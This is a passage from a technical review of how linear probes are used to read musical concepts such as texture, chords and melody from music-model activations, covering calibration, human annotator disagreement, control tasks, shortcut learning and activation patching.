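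*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that detect correct medical statements in language models. The probes ranked statements well, but their predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.341 on average. For one model, the best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the text. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would have produced many conflicting readings that had little to do with the model's activations.

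A common remedy is Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit two numbers, *a* and *c*, and converts the score *s* into

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *c*)))

This reduced the average gap for the medical probes to 0.135, still well above the conventional limit of 0.05. The correction also has to be fitted separately for each probe. *PRISM* (2026), a comparison of models for pathology images, found that linear and MLP probes ranked the models in much the same order but differed in calibration. For a model called UNI, more training labels on one data set worsened the linear probe's calibration but improved the MLP probe's.

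### A conflict that is only apparent

Even two well-calibrated probes can give opposite labels on the same evidence if the concept was more common in one probe's training data. Suppose half the passages in one probe's training set are counterpoint, and the probe gives a passage a 0.70 probability of being counterpoint. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33 to 1. Because the two classes were equally common, these odds come entirely from the evidence in the passage.

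Now suppose the passage comes from a collection in which 10 per cent of passages are counterpoint. Before any evidence, the odds of counterpoint are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 2.33 gives odds of about 0.26, which is a probability of 0.26/1.26, or about 0.21.

Counting passages gives the same result. If the balanced set has 500 passages of each kind, and 70 of the counterpoint passages and 30 of the others receive this score, then 14 per cent of the counterpoint and 6 per cent of the rest receive it. At those rates, in a collection of 1,000 passages with 100 of counterpoint, we would expect 14 counterpoint passages and 54 others to receive the score. Counterpoint would then make up 14 of the 68 passages with that score, or about 21 per cent.

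A probe trained on the balanced set would therefore output "counterpoint", while one trained on the second collection would output "not counterpoint", although both give the evidence the same weight. The balanced probe would have to output 0.9 for the corrected value to reach 0.5. The calculation assumes that the probe's inputs for passages with counterpoint are distributed the same way in both collections, and likewise for passages without it. That may not hold if one collection is Bach and the other is pop.

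In Platt's formula, this correction changes only the constant *c*. *PROBE* (2026), a system for searching databases, uses the same idea. It fits the same slope *a* to two samples but a separate constant to each, so that the share of matches can differ between them.

Labels for related properties, such as key and mode, can also contradict each other when the underlying probabilities agree. Suppose a calibrated key probe gives C major 0.40, A minor 0.30, E minor 0.15, D minor 0.10 and the remaining major keys 0.05 between them. It outputs C major, the most probable key. But the minor keys add up to 0.55, so a mode probe with the same information should output "minor". The two labels can't both be right, even though each is the most probable label for its probe's task. Before counting such a pair as a conflict, researchers should add up the key probe's probabilities for each mode and compare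 the totals with the mode probe's output.

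## Do human listeners agree on the labels?

A probe learns to reproduce the labels in its training data. For melody, chords and texture, those labels usually record an annotator's judgement, so two probes can contradict each other just because their annotators disagreed.

### What counts as the melody?

In 2014, Bittner, Salamon and colleagues published *MedleyDB*, a collection of 122 recordings in which each instrument has its own track. Fourteen had no discernible melody. For the other 108, the researchers labelled the melody under three definitions:

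- The melody is the main line of a single instrument or voice, chosen for the whole song.
- The melody is the main line at each moment, and instruments can take turns playing it.
- The melody is every melodic line, so several pitches can be correct at once.

Suppose a flute plays the right hand of the constructed passage and a guitar plays the left. If only one instrument can have the melody, an annotator would probably label the flute's two long notes as melody. If every melodic line counts, the annotator could label all 14 notes as melody. Probes trained on these two sets of labels would disagree about the guitar, though each would be right under its own definition of melody.

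Melody can also be defined as what a listener would hum if asked to reproduce the piece. Bosch, Marxer and Gómez (2016) used this definition for orchestral music in *Evaluation and Combination of Pitch Estimation Methods for Melody Extraction*. Four people, one of them a researcher on the project, sang along to each excerpt. The researchers kept only the 64 excerpts on which all four agreed about nearly every note, so agreement in this collection is high because of how the excerpts were selected. Before selection, people agreed less on dense and complex melodies.

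Sauvé (2017), in *Prediction in polyphony*, did not filter the music in this way. Three listeners with university training in music, including Sauvé, marked the melody on the scores of seven movements from Mozart string quartets. They could mark only one note at a time, or none if they heard no melody. A rule that always takes the highest note matched 83.9 per cent of each listener's choices on average.

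The match varied little between listeners, which Sauvé takes as a sign of high agreement. But similar scores don't guarantee agreement. Two listeners who each depart from the top line 16 per cent of the time could do so in different places, and so disagree on up to 32 per cent of the music. For the slow movement of K. 499, the scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With three scores, this means the highest and lowest were at least 14 points apart, so those two listeners must have marked different notes in roughly a seventh of the movement or more.

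Some of the differences were about whether a decorative passage was melody. In bar 11 of the slow movement of K. 458, for example, only some listeners marked a scale figure as melodic. Other differences may have come from the rule that only one note at a time can be marked as melody. When two instruments play a tune in canon, the second starts before the first has finished, and a listener can follow both but has to choose one. Sauvé (2019) later analysed such disagreements in quartets by both Haydn and Mozart in *Investigating Melodic Annotation Disagreements in String Quartets*, and asked whether the humming definition suits this music and how form and style affect what people hear as melody.

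### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of labels on which people agree can be misleading. In the Mozart texture labels described earlier, 94.6 per cent of bars contain a melodic layer. Two annotators who assigned that label at random, at the same rate, would agree on about 90 per cent of bars. Kappa corrects for this. If *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

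κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In 2016, Balke, Driedger and colleagues adapted a version for several annotators, Fleiss' kappa, in *Towards Evaluating Multiple Predominant Melody Annotations in Jazz Recordings*. Their small example has three annotators who decide whether a soloist is playing in each of five short time frames:

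| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who mark "playing" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Annotators who mark "silent" | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of pairs that agree | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last row averages 0.6, which is *A*ₒ. Of the 15 marks, 7 are "playing" and 8 are "silent", so two marks drawn at random would match with probability (7/15)² + (8/15)², or about 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is "slight" agreement on the usual scale.

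The study used eight jazz solos, each annotated by four people and two pitch-tracking programs, MELODIA and pYIN. Agreement among the four people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across solos and averaged 0.71. They differed mainly over where notes begin and end. The task was fairly easy because everyone knew which instrument was the soloist. They would probably have agreed less if they had also needed to decide which instrument had the melody.

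The study also shows that a program's score depends on which annotator's labels are the reference. MELODIA detected 74 per cent of the frames in which the soloist was playing according to one person's labels, and 69 per cent according to another's. To avoid choosing one annotator, Balke and colleagues added each program to the group of humans and recalculated kappa. It fell from 0.71 to 0.60 with MELODIA (85 per cent of the human value) and to 0.55 with pYIN (78 per cent).

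These percentages overstate how well the programs agree with humans, because six of the ten pairs in a group of four humans and one program are pairs of humans. If kappa behaves roughly like an average over pairs, agreement between a human and a program was only about 0.44 for MELODIA and 0.31 for pYIN. Evaluating a probe this way would also overstate its agreement with humans.

### Chords

The most detailed evidence on harmony comes from *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music* (Koops, de Haas and colleagues, 2019). Four professional musicians, two guitarists and two pianists, labeled the chord on every beat of 50 pop songs by ear. The songs came from the Billboard collection, which already had reference labels that a third person had compiled from two experts' work.

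The table shows the share of playing time on which labels matched, along with the scores of the best chord-recognition systems in a 2017 evaluation on part of the Billboard collection:

| What has to match | Two annotators | Annotator and reference | Best system and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Root, and major or minor | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| The same, and the lowest note | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
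| Root, quality and any seventh | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The same, and the lowest note | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Two experts differed about a quarter of the time even on the root, the simplest part of the label. Recordings tuned slightly high or low did not explain this. The four experts used 290 different chord labels in total, and only 56 of these appeared in everyone's work. They agreed less on songs they rated as difficult.

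Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. Koops and colleagues asked the musicians to write down chords they could play on their own instrument in a band. In Rick James's "Super Freak", the bass guitar part suggests D and the piano part suggests A minor. The guitarists more often chose chords that fit the guitar part, and the pianists chose chords that fit the piano part. Each choice is reasonable, but a chord probe trained on the guitarists' labels would learn a different task from one trained on the pianists'.

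Discussion can raise agreement considerably. Koops and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two researchers agreed on 94.4 per cent of chord roots after comparing their analyses and correcting what they considered errors. That figure therefore doesn't measure how often two musicians would agree independently.

Some of these differences are more serious than others. *Explaining harmonic inter-annotator disagreement using Hugo Riemann's theory of 'harmonic function'* analyses the same 50 songs with a theory that groups chords by their role in a key. In this theory, C major and A minor can play the same role, although a comparison of roots counts them as different.

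### Patterns, metre and texture

Listeners also differ on which short figures in a melody are important. For *Investigating Musical Pattern Ambiguity in a Human Annotated Dataset*, Ren, Nieto and colleagues digitised markings that 12 graduate students made on six melodic lines by Bach, Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven. The students marked every motif (a short, characteristic musical idea) they found and rated its relevance from 1 to 3. They differed in how many motifs they marked, where each one began and ended, and whether motifs could overlap.

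Agreement rose when the researchers kept only the motifs rated as most relevant, which suggests that people share a sense of the main ideas. It also rose when they allowed larger differences in start and end times, but this is weaker evidence because loosening the test can only add matches. The instructions also contributed to the disagreement. They offered several definitions of a motif and did not require students to mark every repetition, so some students marked all of them and others marked only one.

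For metre, listeners mainly disagree about which level of the pulse to call the beat. Many pieces have several levels that could serve, as McKinney and Moelants point out in *Ambiguity in tempo perception*. *Osu2MIR (2025)*, which collects beat labels made by players of the rhythm game osu!, reports that annotators often agree on tempo and metre, but that one sometimes chooses half the tempo of another.

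Training affects the choice of beat as well. *A case study of deep enculturation and sensorimotor synchronization to real music* (Misgeld, Gulz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight jazz musicians with nine folk musicians, all students at the same college in Stockholm. They tapped along to 20 recordings of jazz and 20 of Scandinavian folk music, some of which has beats of unequal length. The jazz musicians agreed with one another more on jazz than on folk music, while the folk musicians agreed about equally on both. On some jazz recordings, the two groups tapped at different levels of the pulse. A tempo probe trained on one group's taps could therefore give twice the tempo of one trained on the other's, even if each group was consistent.

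Listeners can find different beat labels equally acceptable. In the *GlobalTap* study, listeners rated two sets of beats for 200 excerpts on a scale from 1 to 7. Beats derived from a crowd's tapping averaged 4.67, and the existing reference labels averaged 4.68. On ballroom music, the reference labels scored slightly higher, at 5.14 against 5.01.

No published study seems to have measured how often people agree on texture labels such as homophony and polyphony. The results on melody are probably the best guide, because the distinction between accompanied melody and counterpoint depends on how many lines a listener hears as melodic. On average, Sauvé's listeners heard a melody in all but 2.5 per cent of the quartet music, which suggests that people rarely dispute whether Mozart's music has a melody. It doesn't show whether they would agree that a second line is also melodic.

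The division of songs into sections and subsections also provides some evidence, on a larger musical scale. *Enhanced Hierarchical Music Structure Annotations via Feature Level Similarity Fusion (2019)* compares several people's analyses of the same songs. The annotators averaged 0.66 against one another on a measure where identical analyses score 1.

### Can a probe score higher than people agree?

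Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit for a system's accuracy. *In Search of a Dataset for Handwritten Optical Music Recognition (2017)*, for example, warns that a system that exceeds this limit may be overfitting. Similarly, the 2017 chord recognition systems matched the Billboard labels better than the human experts matched one another, which Koops and colleagues take as a sign that the systems had adapted to particular annotators' habits.

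That may be true, but a system can exceed human agreement without learning anyone's habits. Suppose there are two plausible roots at each moment of a song, and a share *q* of annotators choose the more popular one. Two random annotators then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A probe that always outputs the more popular root matches a random annotator with probability *q*, which is higher unless *q* is 0.5 or 1. If *q* is 0.86, two annotators agree 76 per cent of the time and the probe matches an annotator 86 per cent of the time, the same figures as for chord roots in the table. The calculation is much simpler than real harmony, but it shows that the gap alone is not evidence of overfitting.

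A probe that learns one annotator's habits can in principle reach 100 per cent accuracy on that person's labels, but its accuracy on someone else's is quite uncertain. If two annotators differ on 24 per cent of labels, as for chord roots, a probe that is 86 per cent accurate for the first could be anywhere from 62 to 90 per cent accurate for the second. These limits follow from the same reasoning as those on clashes between mode and key probes.

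Small differences between high scores therefore mean little when the labels come from one person. If a probe's score rises from 86 to 90 per cent, the researchers may have found a layer with better information about harmony, or the probe may just be matching that annotator's judgements more closely. A second person's labels for the test passages would help show which.

### Two accurate probes that disagree

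*vocadito (2021)*, a collection of solo singing, provides an unusually clear example of two annotators labelling consistently but differently. One marked grace notes and other vocal ornaments as separate notes, while the other grouped them into single longer notes. A probe for the number of notes per second could learn either convention. It would predict a high rate for an ornamented phrase if trained on the first annotator's labels, but might predict a low rate for the same phrase if trained on the second's.

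Even good probes can conflict on many bars. Suppose two people label 1,000 bars as either accompanied melody or counterpoint and differ on 240. One probe is trained on each person's labels and matches them 90 per cent of the time. If the probes' errors are independent of each other and of which bars are disputed, exactly one probe fails to match its own labeller on 18 per cent of bars.

On the 760 undisputed bars, the probes conflict when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on about 137 bars if their errors are independent. On the 240 disputed bars, they conflict when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on about 197. The total is about 334, so the probes contradict each other on a third of the bars although each is 90 per cent accurate. More than half of these conflicts are on bars where the annotators differ. If the errors are not independent, the total could be anywhere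 from 40 to 440.

Even two perfect probes would conflict on all 240 disputed bars, so neither better training nor a better music model can remove these conflicts.

### Which labels should a probe learn from?

One solution is to have experts review a single set of labels until it is consistent. Hentschel, Neuwirth and Rohrmeier (2021) did this for the harmony, phrases and cadences of all Mozart's piano sonatas in *The Annotated Mozart Sonatas*, and presented their checking procedure as an alternative way to deal with subjectivity. Every label then follows the same conventions, even in a very detailed analysis, so a probe has a well-defined task. But the labels no longer show which passages were open to dispute. If a probe outputs A minor where the reference has C major, researchers cannot tell whether this is an error or a reading that another expert would have defended.

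Reviewed reference labels are also not necessarily closer to what most musicians hear. Koops and colleagues expected their annotators to agree more with the Billboard labels than with one another, because those labels combined two experts' work. Agreement with the Billboard labels was slightly higher on most measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

A majority vote removes occasional slips and can reflect a broader range of listeners. But it needs at least three people for every passage, and a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Voting note by note can also produce a melody that nobody heard. For this reason, Sauvé kept the three listeners' annotations separate and averaged the scores. Discarding the disputed passages, as Bosch and colleagues did, gives reliable labels but removes the music on which conflicting readings are most likely.

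The remaining option is to train a probe to predict the share of listeners who choose each label. If nine out of 12 people label a passage as accompanied melody, the target is 0.75 instead of 1. A linear probe can use the same training step as before. A well-trained probe would output about 0.75 for similar passages, and a reading near 0.5 would mean listeners are divided.

The main drawback is the labour. Koops and colleagues' annotators needed about 20 minutes per song, so four sets of labels for 50 songs took nearly 70 hours. Four people still give only a rough estimate of the spread. If listeners are evenly divided between two labels, the share choosing either one has a standard error of 25 percentage points in a sample of four, and 14 in a sample of 12. The spread also depends on who is asked, as the jazz and folk musicians show, and it reflects carelessness and unclear instructions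 as well as real ambiguity. Nobody seems to have trained a probe on a music transformer this way.

A compromise that requires less labelling is to train on one reviewed set of labels and collect several people's answers only for the test passages. The study of song structure did something similar when it compared how well its system matched each annotator with how well the annotators matched one another. For texture, a few hundred bars labelled by several people would be enough to show whether a probe errs more often where people disagree.

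## Does a disagreement come from the model or from the probe?

Two probes can contradict each other even when trained on the same labels. The model's activations may contain evidence for both readings, which would be a finding about the model. But one of the probes may have memorised its training labels, computed the answer from information that any network would pass on, or learned a different concept that often occurs with the intended one. Its reading may also depend on which examples happened to be in its training set. Tests exist for each problem, although researchers developed most of them on text and images.

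### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and used that label wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

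selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large MLP can also memorise most of the random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Serikov and colleagues chose logistic regression for their text probes because of its higher selectivity.

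The linear and MLP probes also made different errors on the same words. The MLP probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns. But in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", they often labelled "Systems" as a plural name when the reference label was singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP probes themselves combined the plural ending with the fact that the word was part of a name. If so, the conflict came from the probes, since both kinds received the same activations. Texture probes could conflict in the same way. In the earlier example of contrary motion, an MLP probe could combine the directions of the two voices and output "independent lines", while a linear probe could not.

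A control task for music needs to assign random labels to a unit that takes thousands of different forms, and those forms must recur across the training and test data. If every piano key gets a random label, there are only 88 labels, and even a linear probe may memorise them. If every distinct bar gets one, most test bars never occur in the training data, so all probes score near chance on the control task and look selective. For melody notes, the unit could be the combination of pitch, duration and position in the bar. For texture, it could be the set of pitch classes in a bar, which has 4,095 possible values. Both bars of the constructed passage contain C, E, G and A, so they would get the same random label.

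Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. Similarly, if two music probes use different layers, one may be able to identify the exact notes more easily.

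### Comparing with an untrained copy

A selective probe may still owe its success to the input. To test this, researchers give a copy of the model random weights and train the same kind of probe on its activations. *Unifying Symbolic Music Arrangement* (2024) reports this comparison for a 12-layer music transformer. Linear probes on averaged activations predicted the instrument of a single part, and the root and quality of four chords in a two-bar passage:

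| Concept | Random guess (%) | Untrained copy (%) | Pretrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord root | 8.3 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| Chord quality | 11.1 | 38.1 | 50.1 |
| Instrument | 2.9 | 39.0 | 46.1 |

The untrained copy achieves 74 per cent of the pretrained model's lead over guessing for chord roots, and 83 per cent for instruments. A network with random weights still gives each pitch its own vector, so the average over a passage roughly reflects which pitches occur and how often, and a probe can learn the chord roots from that. Pretraining adds 14 points for chord roots, but comparing the pretrained model only with guessing would make the gain look about four times as large.

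One untrained copy may not be enough, because its score depends on its random weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of brain recordings and found that two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. On sleep staging, untrained copies of three of the six models did at least as well as the pretrained versions. If music models vary as much, confirming the 7-point gain for instruments would require several untrained copies.

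Training may still have had an effect when probes are equally accurate on trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The probe's accuracy was 96.3 per cent, close to the 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6, compared with 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is higher when the labels are harder to learn from the activations, and it separates trained from random networks much more clearly than accuracy does.

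Features computed directly from the music provide a similar baseline. Wei and colleagues used handcrafted features this way for chords and tempo. For texture, the obvious choice is the 62 score measurements that Couturier and colleagues used on Mozart's sonatas.

We can apply the same method to disagreements. Suppose two texture probes disagree on 200 of 1,000 bars, and after we retrain both on an untrained copy of the model, they also disagree on 200. If the two sets of bars were unrelated, we would expect them to share about 40. If they shared 150, the notes and the labels would explain most of the conflict, and we would have little reason to look for its cause in what the model had learned. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for music.

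### When a texture probe detects something else

Probes can also succeed by detecting a property that tends to occur with the concept. Suppose 80 per cent of the counterpoint bars in a data set lie mostly above middle C, but only 30 per cent of the bars with accompanied melody do. A probe that detected only register would be right 75 per cent of the time on equal numbers of each. On test bars with the same range in both classes, its accuracy would fall to 50 per cent. A probe can rely on tempo or composer in the same way, as in the earlier cases of Mozart's slow movements and the Bach fugues.

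Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, estimated how accurately a probe can detect a concept using such shortcuts. They trained an image probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 pictures that it wrongly labelled as containing horses. They then trained a second probe with these pictures as its positive examples, so its training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes detected the real concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the standard probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

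The researchers also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|)

The average similarity was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet". Part of this similarity comes from the method, because the second probe's examples came from the first probe's mistakes. The 74 per cent result is stronger evidence because it comes from new pictures. A researcher could do the same with a counterpoint probe, using accompanied melodies that the probe mislabels.

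In music, related concepts can also have genuinely similar directions. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022), in *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, trained a linear probe for each of 3,635 playlists from the streaming service Deezer, using the activations of MusiCNN, a convolutional network. The probes averaged 83.8 per cent accuracy, but many associated concepts had close vectors, so a single track would set off many probes at once. To measure the overlap, they averaged the probability that the probe for concept *j* gives to the *n* examples of concept *i*:

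*S*ᵢⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ σ(*v*ⱼ · *h*)

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, *h* is the activation for one example, and the sum runs over all examples of *i*. The formula omits the constant for simplicity. If a "slow tempo" probe gave counterpoint passages an average probability of 0.9, tempo and texture would be entangled in the data, the model or both.

Genres blend, so this kind of overlap is not always an error, but it means that several agreeing probes may amount to one piece of evidence. The network can also lack a distinction that the labels make. Afchar and colleagues found that the network could not distinguish Japanese jazz from British jazz, so opposite readings from those two probes would mean very little.

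A more direct test is to score each probe on the labels of every other concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that linear probes on two text models were almost perfect on their own concepts and at chance on the others. For music, the test set would need fast and slow examples of each texture in equal numbers. Otherwise even a perfect texture probe would predict tempo better than chance.

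### Singers and genres

Balancing the training data removes the shortcuts researchers know about. In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) trained probes for singer attributes such as "female vocals" and "Portuguese" on four audio models, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples within each genre. They trained 500 probes per concept on different samples and measured the share of tracks in each genre that got a positive reading. With balanced test data and no bias, that share should be about half.

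The share of tracks in a genre that got a positive reading often differed significantly from half. On MERT, the "female vocals" probes gave too few positive readings for metal, rock and hip-hop, and too many for electronic music, R&B and soul. If half the tracks in a genre have a female singer and only 30 per cent get a positive reading, the probe must have missed the female singer on at least 20 per cent of all the tracks in that genre. Two probes for vocals could therefore conflict mainly in certain genres, even if both were accurate overall.

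Comparing models also helps to locate the cause. Classical music had the second-lowest share of positive readings for female vocals on MERT, but the share was above half on the other three models. Gebhardt and colleagues used the same balanced data for all four, so they attribute such differences to the models. That seems reasonable, since a fault in the labels alone should push all the models in the same direction. But they acknowledge that the probes may still pick up unmeasured properties. For example, female-led and male-led jazz could differ in arrangement as well as voice, and each model may respond differently to the arrangement.

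They also showed how much a probe's reading can change while the model and its activations stay the same. Moving a hip-hop probe's weights towards the "female vocals" direction steadily reduced the share of male singers among its top-ranked tracks.

### Does MusicGen produce clean examples?

Another remedy is to generate the training examples. In *ConceptCaps*, Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski (2026) built a collection of 21,433 clips labelled from a list of 200 attributes, including instruments, genres, moods and tempo. One network learned which attributes occur together in 1,890 human-labelled examples and proposed new combinations. A language model turned each combination into a description, and MusicGen generated a 30-second clip from each description.

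This method produces far more labelled examples than most researchers could collect by hand, and avoids copyrighted recordings. But it preserves the correlations that mislead probes, because it was designed to avoid implausible combinations such as "quiet death metal", which might confuse a model. Quiet death metal would be useful for training a probe, however, because it separates loudness from genre.

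The labels are also less certain than those of programmed clips, because MusicGen may not follow all of its prompt. An automatic measure of similarity between descriptions and audio averaged 0.556, but this does not show how many clips contain the labelled concept, and no listeners checked the clips. Some labels describe attributes of the human voice, which are missing from the audio, so a probe trained on these clips to detect female vocals would have to learn something else, perhaps the genres that usually go with female singers.

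As a demonstration, Sienkiewicz and colleagues applied concept vectors from the clips to a genre classifier. Slow tempo counted towards classical music and acoustic guitar towards country. These results are plausible, but they would look much the same if the probes had partly learned the genres themselves. A further problem arises if the model under study is MusicGen, because any confusion it has between two concepts would affect both the examples and the activations.

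MusicGen's clips are therefore useful for trying out methods, but they are not clean enough to decide between two texture readings. It would be better to have a program write the examples as notes, combining the same tune with either a broken-chord accompaniment or a second melody and keeping the tempo, range and number of notes equal. Aria could take the notes directly, and a synthesiser could turn them into sound for audio models. As with the synthetic clicks for tempo, the results might not carry over to real music.

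### Retraining the probe

Even a probe with a suitable training set can give a reading that is due to chance. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of probes for syntax on seven text models, each trained with three random seeds. On one model the accuracy was the same every time, while on another it was 60.4, 47.9 and 62.5 per cent. Allowing for rounding, all the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples. The largest difference would then be only seven examples.

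A probe can have stable accuracy without having a stable direction. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) probed a puzzle-solving model in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. On Sudoku, probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71 across seeds, while probes for three different kinds of rule violation were more similar to each other, at about 0.95. On mazes, several probes with accuracies of 78 to 85 per cent had no reproducible direction.

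Two probes whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 are about 45 degrees apart. If activations were spread evenly in all directions around a point where the probes' boundaries cross, the probes would disagree on 45/180, or a quarter, of them. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the probes may disagree far less. Researchers should therefore compare the readings themselves.

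Small training sets make probe directions less reliable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes with 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples. To check whether the directions were stable, the researchers resampled the training pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time and compared its direction with the original. They counted a direction as stable if the average cosine similarity was above 0.8. The same test would suit music, where concept sets can be as small as the 30 excerpts used by Foscarin and colleagues.

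With so few examples, the training algorithm matters too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a linear probe that can separate its training data perfectly has no single best solution unless training penalizes large weights. Without that penalty, different algorithms arrive at different directions.

When negative examples are limited, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using them all in one run to get a stable direction, and computing that direction from the difference between the two groups' average activations instead of from classifier weights. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because of the borderline cases mentioned earlier. Conflicting probe readings of one ambiguous passage are more like the second case, so the most useful result is the share of retrained probes that give each label.

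New negative examples cannot correct a bias in positive examples such as the Bach fugues, so researchers should resample the positive pieces too. They should still test separately for shortcuts.

### Checking a clash over the example passage

Suppose a linear probe outputs "melody with accompaniment" for the constructed passage, and an MLP probe outputs "independent lines". Both use the same layer and token of Aria, and both learned from the same labels. It makes sense to begin with the checks that need no new data:

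1. **Retrain both probes.** Train each one about 50 times on resampled pieces, with new negatives and, for the MLP, new starting weights. If either probe's readings are divided almost evenly, the passage is a borderline case for it and there is no stable conflict to explain.
2. **Run a control task.** If the MLP has low selectivity, reduce its hidden layer to about ten units. If the clash disappears, the larger probe may have produced it, although the smaller one may also have lost information that Aria stores in nonlinear form.
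3. **Use untrained copies and raw features.** Train both probes on several untrained copies of Aria, and on measurements of the score. If the same clash appears, the notes and labels are enough to explain it.
4. **Transpose the passage and change its speed.** Within the range of shifts and speeds in Aria's training, eleven transpositions at five speeds give 55 versions with the same texture. If a reading changes with pitch or speed, that probe is relying partly on register or tempo.
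5. **Train on matched examples.** Take both textures from the same movements, with similar ranges and numbers of notes. If one of the readings changes, the original probe had probably learned a shortcut.

If the disagreement remains after all five checks, it probably reflects something Aria learned in training. Testing whether Aria uses that information to generate the next note requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

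## Does the model use what a probe reads?

A probe can be right about a passage even if the model never uses the part of the activation that the probe reads. Suppose an activation has two entries, both 1 for minor passages and −1 for major ones, and the later layers depend only on the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second entry is perfectly accurate, but changing that entry doesn't change the music the model writes. Researchers use activation patching and steering to test whether the model uses what a probe reads.

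Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, an original *x* and a counterfactual *x*′. Researchers run the model on *x*′ and save the activation at one layer, *h*(*x*′). Then they run it on *x*, replace *h*(*x*) with *h*(*x*′) and let the later layers compute as usual. If the output shifts towards what the model writes after *x*′, something in the difference between the two activations affects the output.

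Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the activation:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

Suppose the score of a possible next note were *u* · *h*, for some vector *u*. Steering would then change the score by α(*u* · *v*). If *v* is perpendicular to *u*, the score would not change, however well *v* separates the labels. Later layers are not linear, but for small α the same holds approximately, with the gradient of the score in place of *u*.

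Patching uses an activation that the model produced, but it swaps everything that differs between the two inputs. Steering avoids this by changing a single direction, though it can give the activation values that never occur when the model processes ordinary music.

### One changed note at a cadence

Silberschein and colleagues used both methods on Aria. They searched Bach chorales for a dominant chord followed by the tonic and cut each chorale off after the dominant for Aria to continue. For the counterfactual, they lowered one note of the dominant by a semitone. In C major, this changes G–B–D to G–B♭–D, removing the B that normally leads up to C.

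Aria continued each of the 184 major prompts three times. The share of continuations that went to the tonic fell from 87.5 per cent (483 of 552) to 51.4 per cent (about 284). Many of the others went to the chord on the sixth degree, which is A minor in C major. The tonic was still the most common continuation, so Aria's output also depends on the rest of the chorale.

The researchers then patched one layer at a time, at the last token before the continuation, and scored each result by its first note. Suppose the original prompt leads to C major (C–E–G) and the edited one to A minor (A–C–E). An A then counts as a success and a G as a failure, while C and E do not count because they belong to both chords. If both prompts lead to the same chord, no note can count, so the score depends on the cases in which the edit changed the resolution.

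Patching layers 0 to 5 had little effect. The effect grew from about layer 6 onward, which Silberschein and colleagues take as a sign that Aria works out the harmony progressively. The growth in the last layers is weak evidence for this, because patching the last layer replaces the vector from which Aria computes the next token. The first note then has to follow the edited prompt, whatever the earlier layers did.

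The layer where the effect starts is more informative. The altered note usually has its own tokens at earlier positions, which the patch doesn't change. In the first few layers, the last position has probably received little information about that note, and later layers can still get the original version from those earlier positions. From about layer 6, the last position seems to hold enough information to change the resolution. But patching can't show whether that information concerns the mode, the key or just the missing B.

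### Mode, key and two ways of grouping keys

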